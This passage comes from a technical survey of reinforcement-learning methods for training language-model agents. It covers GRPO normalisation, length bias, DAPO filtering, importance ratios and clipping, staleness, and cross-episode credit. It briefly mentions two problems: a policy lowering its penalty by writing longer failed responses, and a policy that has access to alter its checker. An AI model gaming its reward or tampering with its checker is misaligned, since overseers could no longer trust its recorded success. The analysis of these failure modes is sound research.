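In a group of eight attempts with one success, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. The large advantage of a rare success is dangerous if that success is false.

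Adding up the squared advantages shows what the division by σ does to whole groups:

$$k\cdot\frac{G-k}{k} + (G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G-k} \;=\; G$$

The total is the same for every group that contains both successes and failures, however many of its attempts succeeded. Without the division, a group with k successes in G attempts has a total of k(G − k)/G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed.

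| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Total squared, with division | Total squared, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 8 | 1.50 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 8 | 1.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 8 | 0.88 |

The total squared advantage indicates the size of a group's update if its attempts push the parameters in unrelated directions, but in practice successes have something in common that failures lack. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a mixed group's update under GRPO is exactly σ times the difference between the average direction of its successes and the average direction of its failures. Without dividing by σ, the update is σ² times that difference. If the difference were equally large in all groups, the division would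 narrow the gap between tasks but not close it. An evenly split group of eight would get 1.5 times the update of a group with one success under GRPO, and 2.3 times without the division.

### How much hard and easy tasks count

Subtracting the group mean reduces variance and, apart from a constant factor, leaves the objective alone. Dividing by σ changes the objective. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the task. A small gain in p therefore counts in proportion to

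$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

GRPO weights a task with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximises the average of that function over tasks instead of the average success rate. The weight is 2 for a task that the policy solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. GRPO therefore favours tasks that the policy almost always solves as much as those it almost always fails, whereas rejection sampling, with its weight of 1/p, favours only hard tasks.

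This effect is weaker in small groups. In large groups, the division multiplies the weight of a task with 5% success, relative to one with 50% success, by 2.3. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, the factor is only about 1.3 in groups of eight, because two thirds of these groups contain no success at the harder task and contribute nothing.

They also estimate the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, each with a success rate measured over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, they contribute 14.3% without it and 17.0% with it.

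The same simulation followed 6,000 tasks for 150 updates. Among the quarter of tasks hardest at the start, average success reached 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. But the simulation involved no language model, and each task had its own single parameter, so improving on one task could not worsen performance on another. Step size may also explain part of the gap. Because σ is never above 0.5, dropping the division at least halves every update unless the developer raises the learning rate.

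An experiment with a real model favours dropping the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to express how sure it is of its answers, and the model scored 0.06 higher on average without the division. This result comes from one model on an unusual task, so it is weak evidence about agents. A developer who wants the highest average success rate has a principled reason to drop the division, but one who cares most about hard tasks may prefer to keep it and accept the extra weight on easy ones.

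### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group, in which all the attempts succeed or all fail. The probability of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At the success rates recorded for Big-Math, this happens to 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. Llama solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and Bay and Yearick treat these as problems that no group size can help with. That is slightly too pessimistic, since a problem with a true success rate of 2% would still go unsolved in about a quarter of runs of 64 attempts.

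*DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used variant of GRPO that accepts a group of attempts only if it contains at least one success and one failure. The trainer discards uniform groups, where all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling tasks until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that uniform groups shrink the gradient of the whole batch and make it more sensitive to noise.

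This filter's effect on the objective depends on how the trainer refills the batch. If it draws new tasks from the same pool, a hard task enters the batch less often but has a larger average gradient when it does, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expected gradient keeps its direction but becomes larger, and its estimate becomes less noisy. If the trainer instead resamples the same task until it gets a mixed group, the effects don't cancel. With groups of eight, a task with a 5% success rate would then contribute every time it is drawn, instead of about a third of the time, which roughly triples its weight.

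The extra sampling can take a lot of compute for agents. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the DAPO rule improved the hardest tasks fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. In the first WebShop iteration of the DM-PRM experiments, 14 of 16 groups contained only failures. At that rate, filling a batch with 16 mixed groups would take about 128 groups, or 1,024 attempts, and the trainer would discard the all-failure groups, where a step judge would help most.

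The filter's benefit on mathematics may be modest. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for three small models, DAPO averaged 0.3 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO over five benchmarks. Even this difference does not measure the filter alone, because DAPO also changes how the trainer limits each update and averages over tokens.

### Long and short attempts

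GRPO's original objective also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. The policy gradient contains no such divisor, because the log-probability of an attempt is the sum over its tokens, not their average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show that the division introduces a preference about length. If b is the baseline and L the length, training treats an attempt as if it were worth

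$$\frac{R-b}{L}$$

Shorter attempts receive more credit for success and a larger penalty for failure. At a baseline of 0.5, a 10,000-token failure receives only a tenth of the penalty for a 1,000-token failure. A policy that can't solve a task can therefore reduce its penalty by writing a longer response.

Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces the divisions by length and by σ with division by a fixed constant. They compared it with GRPO on MATH questions, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisors at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the pattern is what one would expect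 from the length divisor.

Many researchers took the growing responses of models trained this way as evidence that the models were learning to think more carefully. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by response length, as GRPO does, causes part of the growth. They found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's own formula does not contain it.

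DAPO takes a third approach and divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Consider just two failed attempts in a group, both with the same advantage, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 9,000.

| Divisor | Weight of a token in the short attempt | Weight of a token in the long attempt | Long attempt's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 1/1,000 | 1/9,000 | 50% |
| All tokens (DAPO) | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 90% |
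| Constant C (Dr. GRPO) | 1/C | 1/C | 90% |

*HISPO* (2026) points out that averaging over all tokens gives longer responses more of the total gradient. This is consistent with the policy gradient, since a long attempt contains more choices, but it also means that most of the noise can come from a few very long attempts. Dividing by each attempt's own length limits their influence but changes the objective. DAPO's divisor removes the preference for long failures within a group but still gives tokens less weight in tasks whose attempts are long, and only dividing by a constant avoids both problems.

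These differences matter more for agents than for single answers, because a failing agent often runs until it reaches the turn limit. If the trainer divides each attempt's loss by the attempt's length, and steps are equally long, each step of a 30-step failure counts a third as much as each step of a 10-step failure. The longer an agent wanders aimlessly, the less each step is penalized.

A trainer could also average the tokens within each step and then add up the steps. A click of 20 tokens would then count as much as a decision with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which is sensible if each step is treated as one choice. But the policy also controls how long its steps are, so the length bias returns within each step, and a bad step receives a smaller penalty per token when it is wordy. Dividing by a number fixed before the attempt begins only rescales the update, while dividing by one that depends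 on what the policy does can change which behavior training rewards.

An attempt cut off by a length limit might have succeeded if it had been allowed to continue. According to the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, penalising such truncated responses adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

### Does GRPO underrate hard tasks?

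Yang and colleagues argue that group comparisons underestimate advantages on hard tasks and overestimate them on easy ones. In their main analysis, they consider only mixed groups and use the recorded outcome minus the group mean, before any division by σ.

Consider a task with 5% success and groups of eight. About two thirds of the groups contain no success and drop out. The average success rate among the rest is 14.9%, because each has at least one success. The group mean therefore overestimates the true success rate p, and the advantages are too low by about 0.1 on average. On a task with 95% success, the same selection makes the group mean too low and the advantages too high. If the success rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, the advantages are too low in every mixed group, since the group mean cannot be less than 1/G.

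The calculation is correct, but it does not show that GRPO's updates give too little weight to hard tasks. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the error averages zero when uniform groups are included, as they are in the expected gradient. In the example, a failure has a true advantage of −0.05. Its estimated advantage averages −0.145 in mixed groups and is zero in uniform ones, for an overall average of −0.044. A success has a true advantage of 0.95 and an average estimate of 0.83. Both averages are seven eighths of the true value, which is the harmless factor of (G − 1)/G introduced by using the group mean as a baseline. If the trainer resampled each task until its group was mixed, the relative weight of tasks would change, but hard tasks would get more weight.

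Their remedy, *history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting* (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the policy's overall success rate and compares each group's success rate with it. The method multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\, e^{\pm\,|\hat p - C|}$$

where p̂ is the group's success rate and λ is a constant. The sign is positive for successes on harder tasks and failures on easier ones, and negative otherwise. With C at 0.5 and λ at 1, a single success among eight attempts counts 1.45 times as much as before, and each of the seven failures 0.69 times.

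Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 25.7 to 27.1 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain on MATH-500 came from the hardest levels, where scores rose by 3.4 points. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 gave averages between 47.8 and 48.1, so most of the benefit did not depend on the history. These results suggest that rare successes on hard problems should get more weight than GRPO gives them, which would be a reason to use a different objective whether or not GRPO's gradient is biased.

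### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Some training methods discard one kind of attempt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the training objective into one part that makes correct responses more likely and another that makes incorrect responses less likely.

Scoring successes 1 and failures 0 uses only the successes, while scoring successes 0 and failures −1 uses only the failures. When the score depends only on the outcome, both schemes have the same expected gradient, because their scores differ by a constant, which acts as a baseline. The choice between them affects only the variance of the gradient estimate.

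The relative weight of tasks changes when the trainer computes group advantages and then discards either the successes or the failures. In large groups, if a task's success rate is p, the successes contribute a fraction 1 − p of its expected gradient and the failures contribute the remaining p. Dropping the failures therefore keeps 90% of the gradient for a task with 10% success, but only 10% for a task with 90% success. Training only on successes thus shifts the emphasis to hard tasks, and training only on failures shifts it to easy ones.

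Intuitions differ on whether successful or failed attempts matter more. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes a conjecture that models learn little from failures, because a hard problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones. It also cites work on preference training in which lowering the probability of bad responses shifted probability to good ones faster than imitation did.

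*Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model already strong in a subject could learn from either successes or failures alone. Where the model was weak, as on logic puzzles, training on successes worked better. Training on failures alone kept the model's outputs more varied, but the variety did not help on the logic puzzles.

One plausible reason is that when training makes a wrong answer less likely, the probability moves mostly to answers that are already likely. If the correct answer has 60% of the probability and two wrong ones share the rest, penalising either wrong answer mainly helps the correct one. If the correct answer has 2% and 98 wrong answers have 1% each, almost all of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to the others. The shares of the gradient that come from successes and failures would have a similar effect, since a strong model succeeds at most tasks and its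 failures then carry most of the signal. An agent starting to train on a long task is usually weak, so discarding its few successes is probably unwise.

### Weighting attempts by their errors

GRPO gives all failed attempts in a group the same advantage, whether the agent made one wrong call or never used the right tool. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) weights whole attempts by the kinds of error they contain. Its agents answer requests over several turns by calling tools. In one example, an agent guesses two airport codes, gets a message that no route exists, and gives up without looking up the codes.

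SEAL labels each turn with fixed rules that use evidence from running the tools, such as the resulting state and the verifier's checks. Each label z has a utility ρ(z) that reflects how clearly the error points to a repair. An unnecessary tool call starts at 2.0, a missing call at 1.5, a wrong final state at 1.0 and a wrong response from the tools at 0.9. A turn that passes has a utility of 1.0. During training, the utility of an error rises if the error is frequent and seldom occurs in successful attempts, but always stays between 0.5 and 2. The weight of attempt j is the average over its turns:

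$$w_j = \sum_z p_j(z)\,\rho(z), \qquad \tilde A_j = w_j A_j$$

where p_j(z) is the share of turns with label z. If two of eight attempts succeed, each failure starts with an advantage of −0.58. A failed attempt with three good turns and one unnecessary call has a weight of 1.25, which makes its advantage −0.72. The larger penalty applies to all four turns, including the three good ones, so SEAL does not provide step credit. The weight also depends on what the agent did, so it changes the objective and makes some kinds of failure more costly than others.

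SEAL also uses the labels to add hints to what the agent sees during training, such as the arguments a tool requires or advice on how to recover from a common error. The agent gets no hints during evaluation. Hu and colleagues trained three models on 400 tasks from BFCL, the benchmark of tool calls, and tested them on 400 others. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | SEAL |
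|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.75 | 9.25 | 14.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.00 | 30.75 | 40.25 |
| ToolACE-2, 8 billion parameters | 32.00 | 38.50 | 46.75 |

Little of this gain comes from the weights alone. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hu and colleagues tested fixed hints and hints chosen using the diagnosis, each with and without the weights.

| Hints during training | Equal weights | Weights from the diagnosis |
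|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.75 | 35.50 |
| Chosen by the diagnosis | 34.50 | 40.25 |

The weights added 0.75 points with fixed hints and 5.75 with chosen hints. Hu and colleagues suggest that the hints turn some groups of failures into mixed groups, the only ones that weights can affect.

That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run. With 400 test tasks, a success rate near 35% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The five-point interaction combines four such rates, so its standard error would be nearly five points if they were independent. Using the same test tasks for all four models should reduce that error somewhat, but differences between training runs would add to it. SEAL as a whole beat GRPO on all three models, and that result is much better supported than any estimate of how much its hints and its weights each contributed.

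## How should attempts from earlier rounds and episodes count?

The policy gradient is an average over what the current policy does. An attempt from an earlier round came from a policy that training has since changed, so stored attempts overrepresent what the agent used to do. Some trainers have the agent imitate its old successes, while others reweight each attempt to allow for the change. A separate problem arises when an agent tries the same task several times in a row, because a failed early attempt may leave a note that makes a later one succeed.

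### Imitating recorded successes

Expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber proposed for board games in 2017, uses a slow search to find better moves than the policy would pick, then trains the policy to imitate them. Zelikman and colleagues' STaR, from 2022, applies a similar loop to language models. The model writes its reasoning for each question, and the trainer keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tunes on it and repeats. If the model answers incorrectly, the trainer gives it the right answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples a large batch and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time.

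In the general form of the update, this kind of filtering gives every success a trajectory weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0. Each step of a success gets a credit of 1, and there is no baseline. If the attempts are fresh and every success counts equally, the result is plain REINFORCE.

The missing baseline then only adds noise, mostly on easy tasks. If the policy solves a task 90% of the time, nine in ten attempts get a weight of 1 although there is little left to learn. A baseline of 0.9 would give each success a weight of +0.1 and each failure −0.9, cutting the average squared weight from 0.9 to 0.09. On a task with 10% success, a baseline of 0.1 cuts it only from 0.1 to 0.09. Unlike GRPO, filtering also keeps changing the policy on tasks the policy always solves, because filtering reinforces whichever solutions were sampled.

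When the trainer makes many passes over the same batch, filtering stops being a policy gradient and becomes imitation of a fixed target. That target is the old policy restricted to its successes:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{p}$$

Here τ is a trajectory, R its outcome and p the old success rate. Suppose the old policy repairs a bug directly in 10% of attempts, repairs it by a roundabout route in 30% and fails in 60%. Perfect imitation of the successful attempts would produce the direct repair 25% of the time and the roundabout one 75% of the time. This eliminates the failures, but the roundabout repair is still three times as common as the direct one. Attempts wrongly marked as successes are also imitated, in proportion to how often the old policy produced them.

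Current agent training also uses imitation to prepare models for reinforcement learning. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math solutions in which another model used Python. With Python available, its score on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 14.6% to 80.4% before any reinforcement learning.

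Some developers also discard some failed attempts during reinforcement learning, as with the search agent Kimi-Researcher. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), who cite this example in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, tested a method that keeps the baseline but gives high-reward attempts more weight. They show that this is equivalent to a reweighted policy gradient plus an imitation term that favours the better attempts. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way earned more reward than one trained with GRPO, while moving about as far from the initial policy. The comparison uses rewards during training, so it doesn't establish that the model does better on new problems.

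### Importance ratios

Even ordinary training uses slightly old data. Trainers usually split a large batch into several parts and update the policy after each, so the later parts come from an earlier version of the policy. A small example from Yao and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a correction. The policy chooses among three actions, and all the data come from an old policy. The push on an action is its share of the data times the difference between its reward and the average reward of 0.58.

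| Action | Reward | Share of the old data | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | −0.174 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 60% | +0.132 |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | +0.042 |

The data are fixed, so these pushes stay the same as the policy changes, and the policy ends up always taking action 2. With fresh data, the average reward would approach 0.8 as action 2 became common, and only action 3 would still earn more than the average.

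*Importance ratios* correct old data by counting each attempt according to how much more or less likely it has become. If π_b is the policy that produced the data and f is any quantity to be averaged, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_b}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_b(\tau)}\,f(\tau)\right], \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_b(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

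An attempt counts twice if it is twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one that produced it. The environment's probabilities drop out, as they do in the policy gradient, so the weight depends only on the probabilities that the two policies gave to the agent's actions. The correction is exact on average if the old policy had some chance of producing every attempt that the new one can produce.

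Multiplying the ratios across steps causes a problem because small changes compound. If the new policy gives each of 100 steps 1.05 times its old probability, the attempt's ratio is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. At 0.95 per step, it is about 0.006. The first attempt then counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, although no step's probability changed by more than 5%.

In practice, increases and decreases in the ratio partly cancel. If each step's ratio is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95, most 100-step attempts end up with a ratio between about 0.5 and 1.5. But the ratios are multiplied across tokens, and an agent may write tens of thousands of them. If each token's ratio varies in the same way, the median ratio after 10,000 tokens is about four in a million. The average is still 1, because a tiny number of attempts have enormous ratios. A batch would usually contain none of these attempts,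 so its gradient would be close to zero. If it did contain one, that attempt would determine almost all of the gradient. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies the same problem for GRPO-style training, where large whole-trajectory ratios raise the average squared size of the gradient estimate.

### Clipping

Most implementations avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. This keeps the weights moderate but biases the estimate. The ratio corrects for the changed probability of the token, but not for the changed probability of reaching the state where the agent wrote it. If the new policy opens the right file four times as often as the old one, edits to that file should count four times as much. The ratio also doesn't correct for how the old policy continued after the edit, which affects the recorded outcome.

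PPO and GRPO add *clipping*, which stops a token from contributing to the update if it belongs to a success and its ratio has risen above 1 + ε, or belongs to a failure and its ratio has fallen below 1 − ε. With the common value ε = 0.2, an action's probability can rise from 1% to only about 1.2% before that example stops contributing, so clipping slows the adoption of rare but correct actions.

Yao and colleagues tested ratios and clipping separately on grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and several amounts of delay. Removing the ratios made almost no difference, but removing clipping made training collapse. This suggests that clipping helps mainly by limiting how far the policy moves, and that the ratios' correction for old data contributes little. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable, except when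 all the data came from the initial policy. In that test, which is the closest of these to training on a permanent store of old attempts, the settings that learned faster were less stable.

### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, return to a ratio for the whole response but take its geometric mean over the tokens. For a response of L tokens, their method, GSPO, uses

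$$s \;=\; \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_b(\tau)}\right)^{1/L}$$

A hundred ratios of 1.05 now give 1.05 instead of 131. All tokens share this number, and clipping keeps or drops the whole response.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that a ratio for one token cannot correct a distribution because it rests on a single sample. The same objection would apply to GSPO's own ratio, which rests on a single sample of each response. In both cases, the averaging happens over many attempts. A better reason to distrust token ratios is the bias described above. GSPO doesn't remove that bias either, because it uses the L-th root of the true ratio, where L is the response's length, instead of the ratio itself. GSPO is better understood as measuring how far each response has drifted and dropping those that have drifted too far.

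That rule can be strict. In the GSPO experiments, a successful response was excluded when its ratio exceeded 1.0004. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the ratio is 1.0007 and the whole response is excluded. In a 10,000-token response, the same change gives 1.00007 and the response stays in. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, the two changes cancel out. *HISPO* objects that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as one unit and doesn't distinguish its segments. This objection is stronger for an agent whose attempt contains dozens of separate decisions.

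GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more efficiently than GRPO on mathematics and coding problems, even though it dropped about a hundred times as many tokens. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the parts it selected for the same response changed, which made its token probabilities fluctuate more than the probability of the whole response. Zheng and colleagues also describe a variant that gives each token its own advantage but uses the response's ratio for all of them. An agent trainer could combine this variant with step credit, but their experiments don't test this.

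### Limits on staleness

Delays grow when the trainer doesn't wait for every attempt to finish. A synchronous system does wait, which leaves much of the hardware idle while the longest attempts run. An *asynchronous* system updates the policy as attempts arrive, so an attempt may start under one version of the policy, finish under another and be used to update a third. The number of updates between generating a token and learning from it is the token's *staleness*, or lag.

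GRPO fits this arrangement badly because it can't compute an advantage until the slowest attempt in the group has finished, and the others go out of date while they wait. Hou and colleagues' SAO samples one attempt per task and uses it immediately, with a critic as the baseline. It also drops every token whose probability ratio lies outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 for mathematics, 0.2 to 4 for coding), whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Under standard clipping, a token from a failed attempt keeps a weight of 5 if it has become five times as likely.

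The table gives accuracy in per cent for the Qwen3 model. The mathematics column averages the four benchmarks that Hou and colleagues report.

| Training | Mathematics with Python | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.7 | – |
| GRPO with two-sided dropping | 79.6 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 83.6 | 29.8 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics comes from dropping tokens on both sides. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its row shows the last result before the collapse. SAO trained for about a thousand updates, and its lead over the improved GRPO appeared only after about 400. The 2.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain, because a single score near 28% on its 500 tasks has a standard error of two points. Hou and colleagues also report that the developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training, so the method runs at a much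 larger scale than most of those described so far.

A simpler safeguard is to reject attempts that are too old. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different limits on the lag. Looser limits slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates. But long attempts age while the agent is still writing them, so a strict limit removes more of the hard tasks and shifts training towards short, easy ones.

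Li and colleagues therefore divide the lag into two parts, one from writing the attempt and one from waiting to use it. Suppose the agent writes half of an attempt under version 10 of the policy and half under version 12. If the trainer has reached version 13 when the attempt is finished and uses it at version 15, the average lag is four updates, two from writing and two from waiting. Their method, PACE, rejects attempts only when more are waiting than the trainer needs. It counts the waiting lag in full but discounts the writing lag if the newer policy still gives the early part of the attempt similar probabilities. On six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered asynchronous training in the same training time, and PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. It also helped when the model solved problems over several turns with tools.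 However, the system still uses compute to generate the attempts it rejects.

When the trainer uses a critic, ratios and age limits still leave an error in the advantages. *COPC* (2026) points out that advantages also go stale, because they depend on what the old policy did after the step. It applies clipped ratios to the temporal-difference errors as well as to the policy update. It reports gains that persist at a lag of 64 updates, with training 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO.

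*Evolution strategies* do not use action probabilities. They run many slightly altered copies of the model and move the parameters towards the copies that scored well. In *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks*, Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the delay on WebShop without correcting for it, and found only a small loss of accuracy even when every score was stale. This is plausibly because each score belongs to a known set of parameters, so there is no product of ratios over steps. The drawback is that the method has to run a large number of altered copies.

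### Credit between episodes

Judging each attempt by its own outcome, as we have so far, is too narrow when an agent makes several attempts, or *episodes*, at the same task and remembers what happened. It could use the first episode to explore and write a note, then succeed in the second. Ordinary training would penalise the exploration because the first episode failed.

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains the agent on the whole series. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, do this with a method called LaMer. After each failed episode, the agent writes a reflection, and the next episode starts from the same initial state with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The series ends at the first success or after N episodes. Step t of episode n receives the return

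$$G_t^{(n)} \;=\; g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from this step to the end of its own episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later episode, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is the discount between episodes.

Suppose an agent has two episodes. If it explores first, it succeeds 10% of the time in the first episode and, after a failure, 90% of the time in the second. If it guesses immediately, it succeeds 40% of the time in each episode. The expected returns are 0.1 + γ × 0.9 × 0.9 for exploring and 0.4 + γ × 0.6 × 0.4 for guessing.

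| Discount between episodes | Explore first | Guess at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Exploring becomes the better choice once the discount exceeds about 0.53. LaMer uses 0.6 by default, so an exploring step in a failed first episode gets a return of 0.6 if the second episode succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with GiGPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same number of episodes per update for both. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

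| Environment | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt and much better over three attempts, as expected of an agent that explores first. The comparison somewhat favours LaMer, because the GiGPO agent never trained on a series of attempts. A developer whose agent gets only one attempt would prefer GiGPO in these two environments. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because the episodes in a series can't run in parallel.

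*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reward success in the last episode instead of the sum over all episodes. It credits each episode with the change in reward from the previous one, $R_n - R_{n-1}$. Without discounting, these changes add up to the last episode's reward. With the paper's discount of 0.6, the earlier rewards don't fully cancel. In a series of two, the first episode's steps receive R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁), or 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂, so early success still counts.

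MAGE trained on series of three episodes. In Sokoban, its success rate rose from 40.6% to 77.3%, against 68.8% for LaMer, and on WebShop it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth episode. These scores count a task as solved if any episode so far succeeded, so they don't show how reliable the last episode is on its own. LaMer scored 70.3% on WebShop in these experiments but 89.1% in its own paper, so the size of MAGE's lead there is doubtful.

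### Memories and skills

LaMer trains the reflection on the reward of the next episode. This is uniform credit again, because a useless reflection gets rewarded whenever the next episode happens to succeed. Running the next episode with and without a reflection would test it directly. Jiang and colleagues did compare types of memory. On Sokoban, the agent solved 34.8% of tasks within three attempts with only the old attempts in its context, 56.4% with only its reflections, and 55.9% with both. Reflections alone also did best on Minesweeper and WebShop.

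A note kept after its task ends is harder to credit because its effects are spread over later tasks, which may differ from the first. "If this test fails, run it again" is good advice in the repository with the faulty February test, but bad advice where the failing test has found a real bug. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that success in one setting is evidence of usefulness there but doesn't justify wider reuse.

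*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent without changing the model's parameters. It edits only the stored *harness*, meaning the prompts, skills, tools and code around the model. It first gives the agent each training question with its answer, much as STaR does after a failure, and allows up to five attempts to produce a *reference trajectory*. A separate judging agent checks that each attempt used suitable tools and reached the answer through valid steps. Only attempts that pass are stored, so repeating the given answer is not enough.

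When the agent later fails a question, another agent compares the failure with the reference and looks for the first action where they diverge. It groups similar errors from a batch of 40 tasks and proposes edits to the harness. A gate rejects edits that copy training answers or add more than five worked examples. The remaining edits must not lower accuracy on the current batch, and may lower it by at most 2.5 points (one task) on each of the two previous batches. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, the system keeps the saved version that does best on separate validation tasks.

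HarnessEvolve raised the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model from 43.4% to 86.9% on an in-house set of questions about telecom networks, where the best competing method reached 65.3%. Removing reference trajectories lowered accuracy more (to 57.8%) than removing the grouping of errors (68.6%) or the gate against copied answers (80.1%). These ablations cover one data set and one model. On three public benchmarks, HarnessEvolve beat the best competitor by only 1.8 to 2.9 points. When used in other agent software, the stored skills improved accuracy or left it unchanged in all twelve combinations of benchmark and framework.

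The ablation supports the use of references, but it doesn't show that the first divergence causes the failure. Two sensible agents may start differently, for example by searching for a function instead of listing the files. An agent that already has the answer may also skip useful steps. If the agent at the February bug knew the fix in advance, it might not read the tests. Attempt 4 would then first diverge at the sensible step of reading them, before it made the wrong edit. The judging agent can reject a reference that skips too much, but this again relies on a model to judge which steps were necessary.

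## How often is a recorded outcome wrong, and why?

Step credit and trajectory weights are both computed from the recorded outcome, so an error in the outcome affects both. How common these errors seem depends on whether they are counted as a share of correct answers or of recorded failures. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If the policy solves half its tasks, 12% of the recorded failures are false. If it solves 80%, that share rises to 36%, because there are more correct answers to reject and fewer real failures.

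Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter: the reference answer; the extraction of the agent's answer and the checker's settings; the checker itself; and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. For agents, the environment is a fifth, because it can crash or time out.

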